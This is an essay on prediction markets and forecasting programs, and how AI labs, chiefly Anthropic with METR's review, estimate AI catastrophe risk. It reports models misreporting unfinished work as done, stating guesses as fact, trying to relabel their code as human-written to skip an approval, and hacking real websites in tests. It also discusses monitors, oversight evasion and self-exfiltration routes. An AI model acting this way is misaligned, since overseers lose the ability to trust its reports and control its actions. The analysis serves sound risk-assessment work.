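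In Google's prediction markets, members of a project's team and their friends made about a tenth of the trades, and they bet more optimistically than other people. They may have believed in the project or wanted managers to see a favorable price. New employees were also too optimistic, perhaps because they took official deadlines to be predictions rather than targets.

The company-wide mood also affected prices. The day after Google's shares rose 2%, contracts on good outcomes cost 3 to 4 cents more than usual. The effect soon disappeared, which suggests that the rise had improved people's mood without giving them any information about the projects.

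An AI lab should expect the same problem. Predicting whether a model will pass its safety evaluation before the launch date is much like predicting whether a Google project will meet its deadline, and the people who know most about it are often on the team. If they are as optimistic as Google's teams were, a contract that pays out if the model causes harm will be priced too low.

Google's market did correct itself. Traders who were more experienced or had made money before tended to bet against the biases, and those who lost money were less likely to come back. By late 2007 the optimism had essentially gone, but this took two and a half years and 70,000 trades. A large crowd may also contain fewer independent opinions than it seems to. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier study of the same market, found strong correlations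 between the trades of people who sat within a few feet of each other.

Ford's market on car features had less time to improve. Every contract started at 50 cents and paid out if a focus group liked the feature enough. Features that divided Ford's employees kept trading at middling prices, although they apparently never won over a focus group. After about two weeks, Ford changed the rules so that contracts paid according to the market's own final price. Traders could then make money by guessing what other traders would think, whether or not customers wanted the feature. A lab running a market on harms ten years away may want to do the same to spare traders a ten-year wait for payouts, but its prices would then never be tested against events.

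Koch's prices showed almost no bias in the comparable tests. Its traders had the most practice, and they forecast things like inflation and the price of spandex in China, which they could not control and their bosses would not blame them for.

### Whether managers acted on the prices

The best evidence that a market changed a decision is an anecdote from Google. The company had failed for six quarters in a row to meet its goal of hiring a senior executive for a new project, and traders had bet heavily against the goal. At a company-wide meeting, an executive joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company", then announced changes to the plans for the team and the type of candidate. Google met the goal that quarter. Managers could already see the problem from the six failures, but the market made it embarrassing enough for them to address.

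Ford said in 2011 that it had dropped a bike carrier and an in-car vacuum partly because of trading in its features market. That market was the worst calibrated of those Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied, but it tended to be too optimistic, so features that looked unpopular there were probably safe to drop. Anecdotal evidence suggests that activity in HP's market influenced the company's official forecast more than once.

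Cowgill and Zitzewitz wanted better evidence than anecdotes, so they hoped to choose at random which of Google's goals would have a prediction market and compare how the goals turned out. They gave up because there were so few goals that they could have detected only an implausibly large effect. A lab with two or three major releases a year would have too few to run this test.

Koch's market could serve its purpose without changing any particular decision. The manager who started it thought colleagues were overconfident, saying flatly that something would or wouldn't happen, and wanted them to get used to thinking in probabilities and facing their mistakes. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that experienced traders make better bets, which is some support for this approach but doesn't show that the same people made better business decisions.

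### Why companies stopped

Information Transfer Economics (2015) quotes Hanson's objection to Tabarrok's claim that corporate prediction markets work well. Hanson said it depends on what "worked" means, since the companies in question had discontinued them. Yagudin and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere. HP's trial seems to have ended when its collaboration with Caltech did, and Google's market stopped after its main advocates left the company.

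Some companies have started new markets after earlier ones ended. *Prediction Markets Improve Forecasting and Risk Management* (McCune, 2008) summarizes a newspaper report that HP's purchasing department had started its own markets about a year earlier, so interest at HP had outlasted the Caltech trial. Google also started a new internal market after Yagudin and colleagues finished their review. But if companies found markets indispensable, they would hardly keep letting them lapse, and their former employees would have taken the idea to competitors.

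Yagudin and colleagues are much more confident that companies abandon prediction markets than about why. They offer several explanations, and the evidence for them varies.

Company prediction markets have too few traders. A public exchange draws its best traders from a huge pool, but a company has only its staff, most of whom have never had to think in probabilities. Two of HP's markets with 12 traders missed actual sales by about half. Secrecy shrinks the pool further. Google kept some projects out of its market because too many people would have learned about them, and it ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue.

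Good questions are hard to write. Yagudin and colleagues say that a useful question must concern something employees know about and managers are unsure about, and must have a clear answer. Their example is who will control the US Senate, which is unclear if the seats split 50–50 or an independent senator sides with one party. Organizers can settle such cases with an arbitrary definition, but then everyone is forecasting something slightly different from what the managers wanted to know. "Serious harm from an AI model" would be much harder to define.

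Staff time costs more than the prizes. Google's prize budget was $10,000 a quarter, whereas Yagudin and colleagues guess that the time employees spent on the market cost about $1.5 million, with a range from $50,000 to $15 million. In another example they give, 20 employees paid $50 to $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a question, which costs $1,000 to $40,000. That is a lot for a slightly better estimate of printer sales, but very little for a decision about whether to buy $80 million of safeguards. Cost is therefore a better explanation of why past markets closed than a reason for an AI lab not to open one.

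Often no decision depends on a forecast. A market may show that a project will be late when the team is already doing everything it can to catch up. Greater accuracy also doesn't help if every plausible forecast leads to the same choice. An institution that buys safeguards whenever the chance of harm is above 8% will buy them at both 12% and 20%, so distinguishing between those two wouldn't change its decision.

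Finally, markets make managers uncomfortable. A public record of forecasts can show that a confident manager predicts no better than anyone else. Betting also gives some employees a reason to hope that their colleagues' projects fail, and seeing winners and losers every day may hurt morale.

### Politics or poor value

Advocates reply that the discomfort explains nearly all of the disuse, so disuse is weak evidence about accuracy. In Hanson's example, members of a hiring committee claim to want the best candidate for the company, but they really want someone decent who will also be an ally. A market on which candidate would perform best would make this pretense hard to keep up, so no member would ask for one.

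Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had an internal market shut down or restricted after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became such a famous debacle that they expect most readers would recognize it. Yagudin and colleagues describe a similar market at Siemens, which predicted that a software project would miss its deadline when the company's planning tools still showed that the deadline could be met.

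Cowgill and Zitzewitz also suggest less cynical motives. Managers may already have known about the problem and wanted to keep it from the wider staff, since optimistic employees may work harder. A price that forecasts the failure of a major product could also be inside information, which would force a listed company to restrict its employees' share trading or warn investors early.

All of these motives could exist even if the markets were accurate. But they explain only four cases, and the HP and Google markets seem to have ended because the people who ran them moved on. Managers who valued the forecasts could have found replacements. The gains were also small enough to overlook. Yagudin and colleagues note that a company may abandon a method that makes its decisions 20% better because nobody notices the difference. They think academics have reason to overstate the promise of markets, and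 they advised Upstart against setting one up except for limited uses or questions about the wider economy.

The politics argument probably explains why companies closed some markets that were working, but it can't show that most of the closed markets were worth keeping. The argument should worry AI labs more than carmakers, because a market on whether a new model is dangerous is useful only if it sometimes produces unwelcome forecasts. The four managers who intervened did so when their markets produced such forecasts.

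### Governments and their own forecasters

The most famous government program was the Policy Analysis Market, in which people would have traded contracts to help predict events such as terrorist attacks. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had helped to fund HP's markets, planned it. Politicians including Senator Ron Wyden found the idea "grotesque", and the Pentagon dropped it in July 2003, before the market had made any forecasts. OODA Loop (2003) reported that supporters called the cancellation purely political and said it would deprive intelligence agencies of a tool with a good record elsewhere. One of these supporters had a DARPA grant to design markets on hybrid cars and the spread of the disease SARS. The idea of someone profiting from an attack seems to have caused the outcry, and a market on AI disasters would also let people profit from harm.

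The US intelligence agencies later ran the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on a classified network, open only to government staff. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the market with the reports that analysts normally write. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and posted the same events on the market. Analysts usually express probabilities in words such as "likely", so experienced analysts who weren't trading on the market read the reports and estimated the probabilities that the wording implied. The market's forecasts were more accurate than those estimates.

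This design is fairer to analysts than most earlier comparisons, which made experts state numbers when they were used to writing prose. The events also came from the analysts' own reports, which favored them. But the scores depend on how readers interpreted the wording. If an author meant 90% by "likely" and a reader took it to mean 70%, the report loses accuracy that the author had. That loss should count when judging which product serves policymakers better, because policymakers have to interpret the same words, but not when judging whether analysts or traders understand the world better.

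Mandel (2019) replied that it is too soon to tell whether the market is more accurate. Mandel agreed that the question is important, since an intelligence failure can cost billions of dollars and lead to many deaths, and even a small gain in accuracy would justify spending millions. One comparison based on 41 reports is weak evidence for changing how an entire intelligence service works.

Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) found that the agencies had made negligible use of the market, or of the polls from the forecasting tournament that IARPA sponsored, in their intelligence reporting. They interviewed national security professionals and identified three main barriers. Bureaucratic politics got in the way, decision-makers weren't interested in probabilities, and many people didn't know what the platforms could do. Many officials seem never to have looked at the forecasts, whereas managers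 at the four companies stopped markets whose forecasts they didn't like.

Perry World House (2022), a report from a policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, also draws on interviews and lists more practical obstacles, including where a program sits in the bureaucracy, how easy the software is to use, how organizers write the questions, and whether official standards for analysis call for probabilities. A regulator could fix most of these by decree, for example by requiring every risk assessment to include a probability and show the panel's forecast beside it.

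Intelligence officials also have reasons to distrust any single number. Barbara Mellers, a leader of the Good Judgment Project, said in Washingtonian's *US Agencies Are Using the Web to Pick Our Brains* (2015) that agencies were blamed for failing to connect the evidence before the September 11 attacks, and then for connecting too much of it before the Iraq war. Someone who expects punishment for either mistake may prefer vague wording. AI regulators could be in the same position, criticized for blocking a harmless model one year and for allowing a harmful one the next.

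### Britain, INFER and RAND

Britain has a government forecasting tournament called Cosmic Bazaar. *Maybe the US needs it's own 'forecasting tournament'*, a press article copied to a military forum, says Britain hoped to draw in European allies. The Czech Republic was using software from the company that supplies Cosmic Bazaar's for public tournaments involving several agencies, and another European government had run a classified version. The article says that American programs had struggled for money and acceptance in the same period, and that the US intelligence agencies had no active tournaments left. Little is public about how accurate Cosmic Bazaar's forecasts have been, or whether they have changed any decision.

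The best public archive comes from a US platform that CSET, the Georgetown research center, started under the name Foretell. It then moved to the University of Maryland as INFER, and in 2024 to RAND, which renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Anyone could take part, and the questions covered geopolitics, technology and policy. In May 2025 RAND still aimed to make it the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025), but it has since closed, and RAND keeps a read-only archive. Over seven seasons, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions, 298 of which the organizers scored. About 184,000 of the forecasts came with written reasons.

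The evidence on accuracy mostly compares the platform's forecasters with each other. RAND (2024) reports that 50 top performers it had picked as "Pro Forecasters" consistently beat the rest of the crowd that year. This fits the tournament finding that choosing good people helps a lot, but it doesn't show that the crowd beat the analysts it was meant to assist. One RAND team studying China's chipmaking tools was comparing the crowd's forecasts with those of its own analysts. A government would need that comparison across many questions.

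One question in the archive shows how a crowd can rely on public information. In spring 2022, 67 people forecast Intel's second-quarter revenue. The company had told investors to expect about $18 billion, and the crowd gave a 67% chance to the range from $18 billion to $19 billion and 1% to anything below $17 billion. Revenue came in below $17 billion. Events that a well-calibrated crowd rates at 1% do sometimes happen, so this miss is weak evidence about INFER's overall accuracy. But Intel's own sales staff might have known more than the company had told investors, which is the reason to have an internal market as well as a public one.

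RAND describes how people used INFER's forecasts, but not whether any official acted differently because of them. In 2024 the forecasts contributed to research on Russian disinformation in Germany, and to work for an unnamed government client that wanted to make decision-makers more aware of unlikely but serious events. These are reasonable uses, but RAND's *About INFER* also lists early warning and guidance on where to spend money among the program's aims. Those would have been easier to check, and a record of which budgets changed after which forecasts would have been enough to do it.

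A State Department bureau that works on narcotics and law enforcement also used forecasting tournaments like those the Good Judgment Project developed. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, presents this as a case study and argues that, besides good forecasts, agencies must decide how much they value each outcome and be organized to change course when the probabilities change. The simple 8% rule for buying safeguards is a small example of this, since it sets in advance how the institution will respond to a given forecast. Few of the programs described here seem to have had such a rule.

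### What the longer-lived programs shared

Koch's market ran for nearly five years in Cowgill and Zitzewitz's data, the Intel test was also long-running, and the platform that became INFER lasted seven seasons. These programs have some things in common, but three cases are weak evidence, particularly as Koch's market was apparently among those that later closed.

Koch, Intel and INFER all asked about things that someone outside the project already wanted to forecast, such as commodity prices, sales or foreign policy. A senior manager in strategic planning backed Koch's market, Intel needed sales forecasts anyway, and INFER existed to serve government clients. Google's market began as a side project that employees ran in the time the company gave them for their own ideas, which may be why it didn't continue after they left.

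Their questions also tended to resolve within months, so participants soon learned how they had done. At Koch, most markets resolved monthly and almost nobody dropped out. At Google, traders who did well were more likely to return the next quarter, which filtered out weaker forecasters. A program on questions that resolve slowly would lose that benefit, and its participants might drop out.

RAND now seems to favor making forecasting part of analysts' existing work. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (May 2026) argued that forecasting should complement established methods such as scenario planning. Building forecasts into that work would address some of the barriers that Samotin and colleagues found, since officials wouldn't have to visit a separate platform to see a probability. But it would also make it easier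 for a skeptical author to leave the forecasts out of the final report.

A lab could copy much of this by running regular questions on benchmark scores, security flaws and the date of a competitor's next release, with a named manager who has to use the answers. Questions about the safety of its own models would be harder. Koch's traders could say what they thought about the price of spandex because nobody's career at Koch depended on it, whereas a forecast that the lab's next model is unsafe would be bad news for the people who decide whether the market stays open.

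## How AI risk has been estimated so far

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could take over the work of AI researchers. It relied mainly on asking 16 of its technical staff, and used neither a market nor a scored poll. Anthropic has published enough about its risk ratings for outsiders to see how staff opinions became an official verdict.

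Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that automating research with AI could speed up technology enough to upset the balance of power between countries. If the AI also had dangerous goals, people could lose control of civilization. The company concentrated on AI research because it understands that field best and expects it to give early warning for other fields.

Automated tests could no longer settle whether Opus 4.6 matched an entry-level researcher. It came close to the maximum score on most tasks in one internal test suite. On another it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 threshold below which the company would have ruled out a match. So survey respondents judged whether three months of work on the model's tools and surrounding software had a better than even chance of making it a drop-in replacement for such a researcher.

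According to the report, none of the 16 thought so. They said the model couldn't manage week-long, ambiguous tasks by itself and didn't know enough about the organization to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card, the safety document it publishes with a release, that five of the 16 had at first chosen something other than the lowest option. Staff running the survey then messaged them. The company reported that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, didn't expect the model to be dangerous but thought the process looked flimsy. He pointed out that only 11 of 16 had given a strong signal at first,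 and that groupthink and professional pressure could have affected the rest.

### What METR found wrong with the survey

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the model-testing organization METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this.

One of its most serious objections was to the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a person who thought replacement almost impossible and a person who thought it nearly as likely as not would have ticked the same box. If the five assessors from the earlier sections had answered this question with 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%, they would have appeared unanimous. The productivity question let people give their own figures, and their answers differed more than twentyfold. People may have disagreed just as much about replacement,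 but these options would have hidden it.

An answer of "under 50%" can't be scored afterwards either. If the event doesn't happen, someone who meant 1% should get a Brier score of 0.0001, and someone who meant 49% should get 0.24. Anthropic could have used the survey to start building track records for its staff, but it didn't collect the specific probabilities needed.

The options also left the size of the risk unclear. The chance of a catastrophe by this route is the chance that AI can automate research multiplied by the chance of a catastrophe if it can. If the second chance is 10% and the first is known only to be below 50%, the risk could be almost 5%. If the first is below 1%, the risk is below 0.1%, which more people would call very low.

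Anthropic's partial answer was that replacing an entry-level researcher is much easier than automating a whole research department, so staff with consistent estimates must give the second a lower probability. A survey that put the easier event at 1% would have been strong evidence against the harder one. But an upper limit of 50% on the easier event is little evidence about the harder one, and METR noted that the danger doesn't require full automation. Progress might still speed up enormously if AI wrote the code, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction of research.

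METR also doubted that staff could judge such things well. Its randomized trials of how AI affects software developers' work had made it skeptical of people's own estimates, especially when people who hadn't used a model much estimated the most it could do. The forecasters in the persuasion tournament didn't work as closely with the models as staff did, and they also underestimated AI progress.

METR rated its other objections to the survey as minor. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, a higher level on the company's AI Safety Levels scale, and its first line described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling that level out or in. A table heading described abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Each of these could have nudged staff toward lower answers.

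The follow-up messages went only to people whose answers implied more risk. Suppose all 16 believe the chance is 20%, but four misread the question as being about a more likely outcome and write 60%, and another four misread it as being about a less likely one and write 2%. The mean of the written answers is 25.5%. If the organizers question only the four who wrote 60%, and they correct their answers, the mean drops to 15.5%. If the organizers question all eight and all eight correct their answers, the mean is the 20% that everyone believes. With Anthropic's options, the organizers couldn't have identified the four low answers, because 2% and 20% fall under the same option. METR had no reason to think the messages put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of them. The usual deliberation methods would have avoided the problem by asking everyone for reasons and collecting a second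 private estimate.

METR also considered the small sample a minor weakness. If 17% of the staff thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about one time in twenty. A larger survey would help, but for this purpose, including the few people who have pushed the model hardest matters more.

METR (2026) found another problem in the report as first published. One of the five never directly answered the question again, but Anthropic counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that the respondent "was clearly answering something different". METR thought an accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't answer directly. It expected Anthropic to correct this.

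METR recommended adding an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. It also wanted a larger sample, neutral wording and a description of how long each person had used the model. It suggested that Anthropic track things that might give earlier warning, such as spending on AI research and the efficiency of training methods.

METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but says it would probably have disagreed without other evidence. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field. This evidence shows that the company's answer was probably right, but most of it arrived too late to help anyone decide whether to release the model.

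Anthropic could veto the review because the arrangement was still a pilot. The company removed nothing, and METR wants future agreements to allow only sensitive details to be redacted.

### The next survey, and what replaced it

The next survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026 as a striking leap over Opus 4.6 and gave only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that one of 18 participants thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Four others gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on its tools. Anthropic did not follow up with participants this time, but suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers, as it had before.

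Those figures allow a rough calculation of the mean, which the February survey didn't. If the one person was certain, the four meant exactly 50%, and the other 13 all put the chance at zero, the mean is 3/18, or about 17%. Any answer above zero from the 13 would raise it. Even if the one person was barely more confident than the four, the mean would be at least about 14%. The median could still be close to zero. Anthropic correctly concluded that the results were consistent with the model not being a replacement, but they were also consistent with a one-in-six chance that it soon would be.

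The two surveys also give some reason to doubt the method. Before the follow-up, 5 of 16 people had given Opus 4.6 one of the higher answers, compared with 5 of 18 for the much more capable Mythos Preview. The samples are too small to show a trend, and the surveys may have differed in wording or in who took part, but a good measure of how close AI is to replacing researchers should probably have risen between the two models.

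One official, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, made the final decision. Anthropic says the officer talked to employees, watched how research was going, and made a qualitative judgment that the model was nowhere near replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. The officer can weigh evidence that no survey question covers, such as the kind of mistake a model keeps making. But outsiders can't recompute the judgment or see how many colleagues disagreed with it, and Anthropic says the basis for the judgment is inherently hard to make legible.

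By June, Anthropic was sharing more of the evidence with outsiders. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, has no heading for a staff survey. Its main evidence is the company's own heavy use of the model, illustrated with failures from a sample of 886 everyday tasks. In 41 of them, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact. In 16, it reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't, and in nine it tried to get around a restriction. In one case it tried to label its own code as a person's so that the code would need one approval instead of two, but a permission check stopped it.

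These examples are better evidence than a ticked box because readers can judge them. They would be even more useful alongside the error rate of human researchers on the same tasks, since junior employees can also report unfinished work as finished.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report added a test called CoBench, which the blogger thezvi (2026) describes in detail in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview solved reliably. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

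The 85% figure is a judgment, but it is on record before any model has reached it. It would also make a good forecasting question, because staff could estimate how likely a model is to pass 85% by a certain date and check their estimates against the result within a year or so.

Benzinga (2026) reports that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic staff merged into the company's main codebases. The August report says AI has made the company's internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It adds that Anthropic is less confident in this assessment than it was, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

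### Has a model crossed the line, or can nobody rule it out?

Anthropic's judgments about biological weapons rely more on outside experts. In one exercise for the June card, two-person teams worked for two days on a plant pathology problem with the help of Mythos 5. Teams of general biologists with PhDs did better overall than teams that included specialists in the field. Expert graders thought each team had produced the equivalent of 40 to 95 days of work. Several other experts who tested the model said it gave them help they would normally seek from a specialist consultant.

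Anthropic nevertheless decided that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, which a model meets if it can stand in for the rare specialists needed to develop them. The model seldom had ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to go along with flawed plans. Nobody could test its biological designs in a laboratory before the launch. The company said the judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and rated the risk as low but higher than for any previous model.

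A yes-or-no verdict loses a lot of information in a case this close. Suppose the assessors thought there was a 45% chance that the model met the threshold. If the rule is to report whichever answer is more likely, the official finding would be "no", just as it would at 2%. But an institution that requires safeguards once the probability reaches 8% would require them at 45% and not at 2%.

Changing the burden of proof works much like lowering the probability at which an institution acts. For known biological weapons, Anthropic treats its models as dangerous by default unless it finds compelling evidence that they aren't. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger “Model 2”* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber abilities. "We can't rule it out" might mean 5% to one person and 30% to another, so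 the phrase leaves the company a lot of discretion. A lab could remove that discretion by stating beforehand what probability counts as ruled out. Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 in effect used a threshold of 50%.

### What "very low" means

Anthropic publishes its overall verdicts as words. Its ratings of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI changed as follows.

| Date | Document | Rating |
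|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Risk Report | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview system card | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 system card | Low in the summary, later corrected to very low |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 system card | Very low, for Fable 5 |
| August 2026 | Risk Report | Low |
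| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 system card | Low |

The "very low" risk rating first appeared in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) or shortly before it. By April 2026, Anthropic was applying the same phrase to a model it considered riskier than its earlier ones, so "very low" had come to cover a higher level of risk.

The June entry shows how easily "low" and "very low" are confused. The summary of the Mythos 5 card said "low" when it came out on June 9, and on June 25 Anthropic changed it to "very low" to match the detailed section. When the rating did rise to "low" in August, a reader who noticed the change might have wondered how much the difference meant to the people writing the documents. The February report had already called the risk from automated research "low" in one paragraph and "very low" in another. An editor would probably have caught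 that inconsistency if the paragraphs had said 2% and 0.2%.

thezvi argues that there is no strict definition separating very low, low and medium, and would have been inclined to rate the August risk as medium. Without definitions, it's impossible to tell whether thezvi and Anthropic disagree about the danger or only about the vocabulary.

Anthropic has withheld a number in at least one case, saying that the probabilities connected with automated research are hard to assess and that it has no consensus on a specific likelihood. That is a fair reason not to present a single figure as everyone's view, but the company could pool the individual estimates with rules made for groups that disagree, or publish them separately. A stronger reason to withhold a number is that people would quote a figure such as 0.3% as though someone had measured it. Publishing a range or a list of differing forecasts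 would reduce that problem.

Words are also too coarse for decisions about very large harms. To show how much a pandemic can cost, the February report cites an estimate that COVID-19 would reduce economic output by $13.8 trillion by 2024. If $80 million of safeguards would certainly prevent a loss of that size, they would be worth buying at any probability above about 1 in 170,000. Probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a million could both pass for "very low", and the safeguards are a bargain in the first case and a waste of money in the second. (Whether anyone can tell such small probabilities apart is another matter.)

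### Why the rating went up in August

Anthropic made the August change because it had come to doubt its own argument. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the move to "low" reflects greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. According to thezvi, the Risk Report says its arguments probably still support "very low".

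Doubt about its own analysis can be a good reason for a company to raise a risk rating. Suppose the company's analysis puts the risk at 0.1%, but the company thinks there's a 10% chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the true figure is 5%. Its overall probability should then be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%. That is six times the original estimate, even though the company still thinks its analysis is probably right. When the estimated risk is tiny, most of the overall risk can come from the possibility that the estimate is wrong.

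The cybersecurity tests gave Anthropic good reason for doubt. According to thezvi, its models had unintended open access to the internet on 141,006 occasions, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records after an incident at OpenAI.

This weakens the August report's repeated argument that monitoring would have caught serious misalignment if it existed. Suppose an assessor starts with a 5% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. If monitoring would catch the problem 90% of the time, a clean record should lower her estimate to about 0.5%. If it would catch the problem only half the time, her estimate should fall only to about 2.6%. A clean record is much weaker evidence of safety once the monitors are known to have failed, even if the failure had nothing to do with misalignment.

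thezvi notes that the report also retroactively raised one of its February risk ratings from "very low" to "low". The Next Web covered the revision alongside the report's disclosure that the company had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off. The February rating came to look too low without a catastrophe happening. A lab could therefore test its risk assessments partly by asking the assessors to forecast what later audits will find, such as how many safeguards were switched off, because those questions resolve within months.

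### A formula filled in with words

The August report does break the risk from misalignment into parts that could be given numbers. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the structure. Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned behavior with its safeguards in place. It treats deliberately engineered misalignment and harm by routes it hasn't thought of separately, and argues that both risks are low. The remaining risk is from naturally occurring misalignment that does harm by one of eight listed routes, such as a model copying itself outside the company or poisoning the training data of its successors.

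That remaining risk has three parts: misalignment the company knows about, unknown misalignment that shows up across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. Each is the product of the probability that the misalignment exists, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The post reports how the company estimates these factors.

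| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, across many situations | Very low | Not stated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, only in some situations | Low for probability and harm combined | (combined) | Low |

Ratings such as "low" and "somewhat low" can't be multiplied because they have no exact values. Two factors rated "low" multiply to 0.25% if "low" means 5%, but if it means 1%, they multiply to 0.01%, which is 25 times smaller. Every extra factor widens the gap, so a formula with nine factors compounds the vagueness of the ratings, though it also lets critics see which step to dispute.

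The factors also depend on one another. The report's most important claim is that the company's models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately evade its oversight. According to thezvi, the report acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if that one were false. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it's false. If it is true, the chance of dangerous misalignment is 1% and safeguards would miss 10% of the harm. If it is false, the figures are 20% and 80%. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 16%, or about 0.9%. Treating the factors as independent would mean multiplying their averages, about 2% and 13.5%, which gives under 0.3%, less than a third of the correct figure.

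The organizers of any panel that estimates a risk one step at a time should ask for the probability of each step twice, once assuming that the models can evade oversight and once assuming that they can't, and then ask how likely each assumption is. The answers to that last question would probably show most clearly where the assessors disagree.

The February report had a similar gap in its account of sabotage. It gave priority to sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half, but it didn't state the baseline, so a 50% increase could take the risk from 2% to 3% or from 0.02% to 0.03%. The report also distinguished the risk that Anthropic adds to what other developers already cause from the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Survey writers have to specify which risk they mean, since an employee might reasonably put the first at almost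 nothing and the second at several percent.

### What the rules ask for

Anthropic doesn't require itself to estimate the probability of harm. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, says a developer whose models reach a dangerous threshold should make "a strong argument" that they won't cause catastrophe. The company says it can't yet specify in detail which tests or safeguards will be enough, and admits that developers may therefore have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

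The policy is much more exact about capabilities. One of its thresholds is a doubling in the rate of AI progress. By its explanation, if a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at the doubled rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase. Staff could forecast whether that will happen and check the answer later, but the policy has no comparable measure for "low" risk.

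Legal obligations overlap only partly with this policy. According to the September system card, Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for laws and codes such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's Code of Practice. The EU code has developers assess the probability of each systemic risk. Anthropic says its Risk Reports may serve some regulatory requirements, but they aren't designed to meet all of them and don't use the legal definitions of catastrophic risk. A regulator can't get a probability from a Risk Report, and "low" there may not refer to the same event as an entry in a compliance document.

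Outside reviewers could compare companies by asking them all the same questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that gave METR more access to private information and more editorial independence than its earlier reviews. METR thinks outside assessments of this kind should become regular practice across the industry. A reviewer with that access could also ask staff at all four companies one well-worded question, let them answer with any percentage, and publish the spread without saying who gave which answer.

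## Risks that are distant, catastrophic or hard to verify

Suppose a reviewer asked staff at all four labs for the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years and wanted to reward the best answers. A trader betting on the same question might have to lock up her money for up to a decade. If she bet on a catastrophe and it happened, she might not survive to collect, and if she did, people might still dispute whether AI had caused it. These problems affect markets most, but they also affect scored polls, and expert panels avoid only some of them.

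### Ten years of locked-up money

A prediction market contract normally earns no interest. Suppose a trader puts the chance of the catastrophe at 11.6%, the mean of the five assessors' forecasts, and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. Over ten years, a dollar invested elsewhere would grow to 1.04¹⁰, or $1.48. The contract's expected payout is 11.6 cents, so it beats the other investment only if it costs less than 11.6/1.48, or 7.8 cents. The opposite contract has an expected payout of 88.4 cents, so it is worth buying only below 59.7 cents, when the main contract costs more than 40.3 cents. If the main contract costs between 7.8 and 40.3 cents, she does better by buying neither.

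The five assessors would not trade with one another, because the one at 40% would pay at most 27 cents and even the one at 1% would bet against the catastrophe only if the price was above 33 cents. Hanson's automated market maker would let them trade, but the price would be misleading. If it opened at 5 cents, the most worried assessor could push it up to 27 cents, and none of her four colleagues, who all say 10% or less, would find it worthwhile to push it back down.

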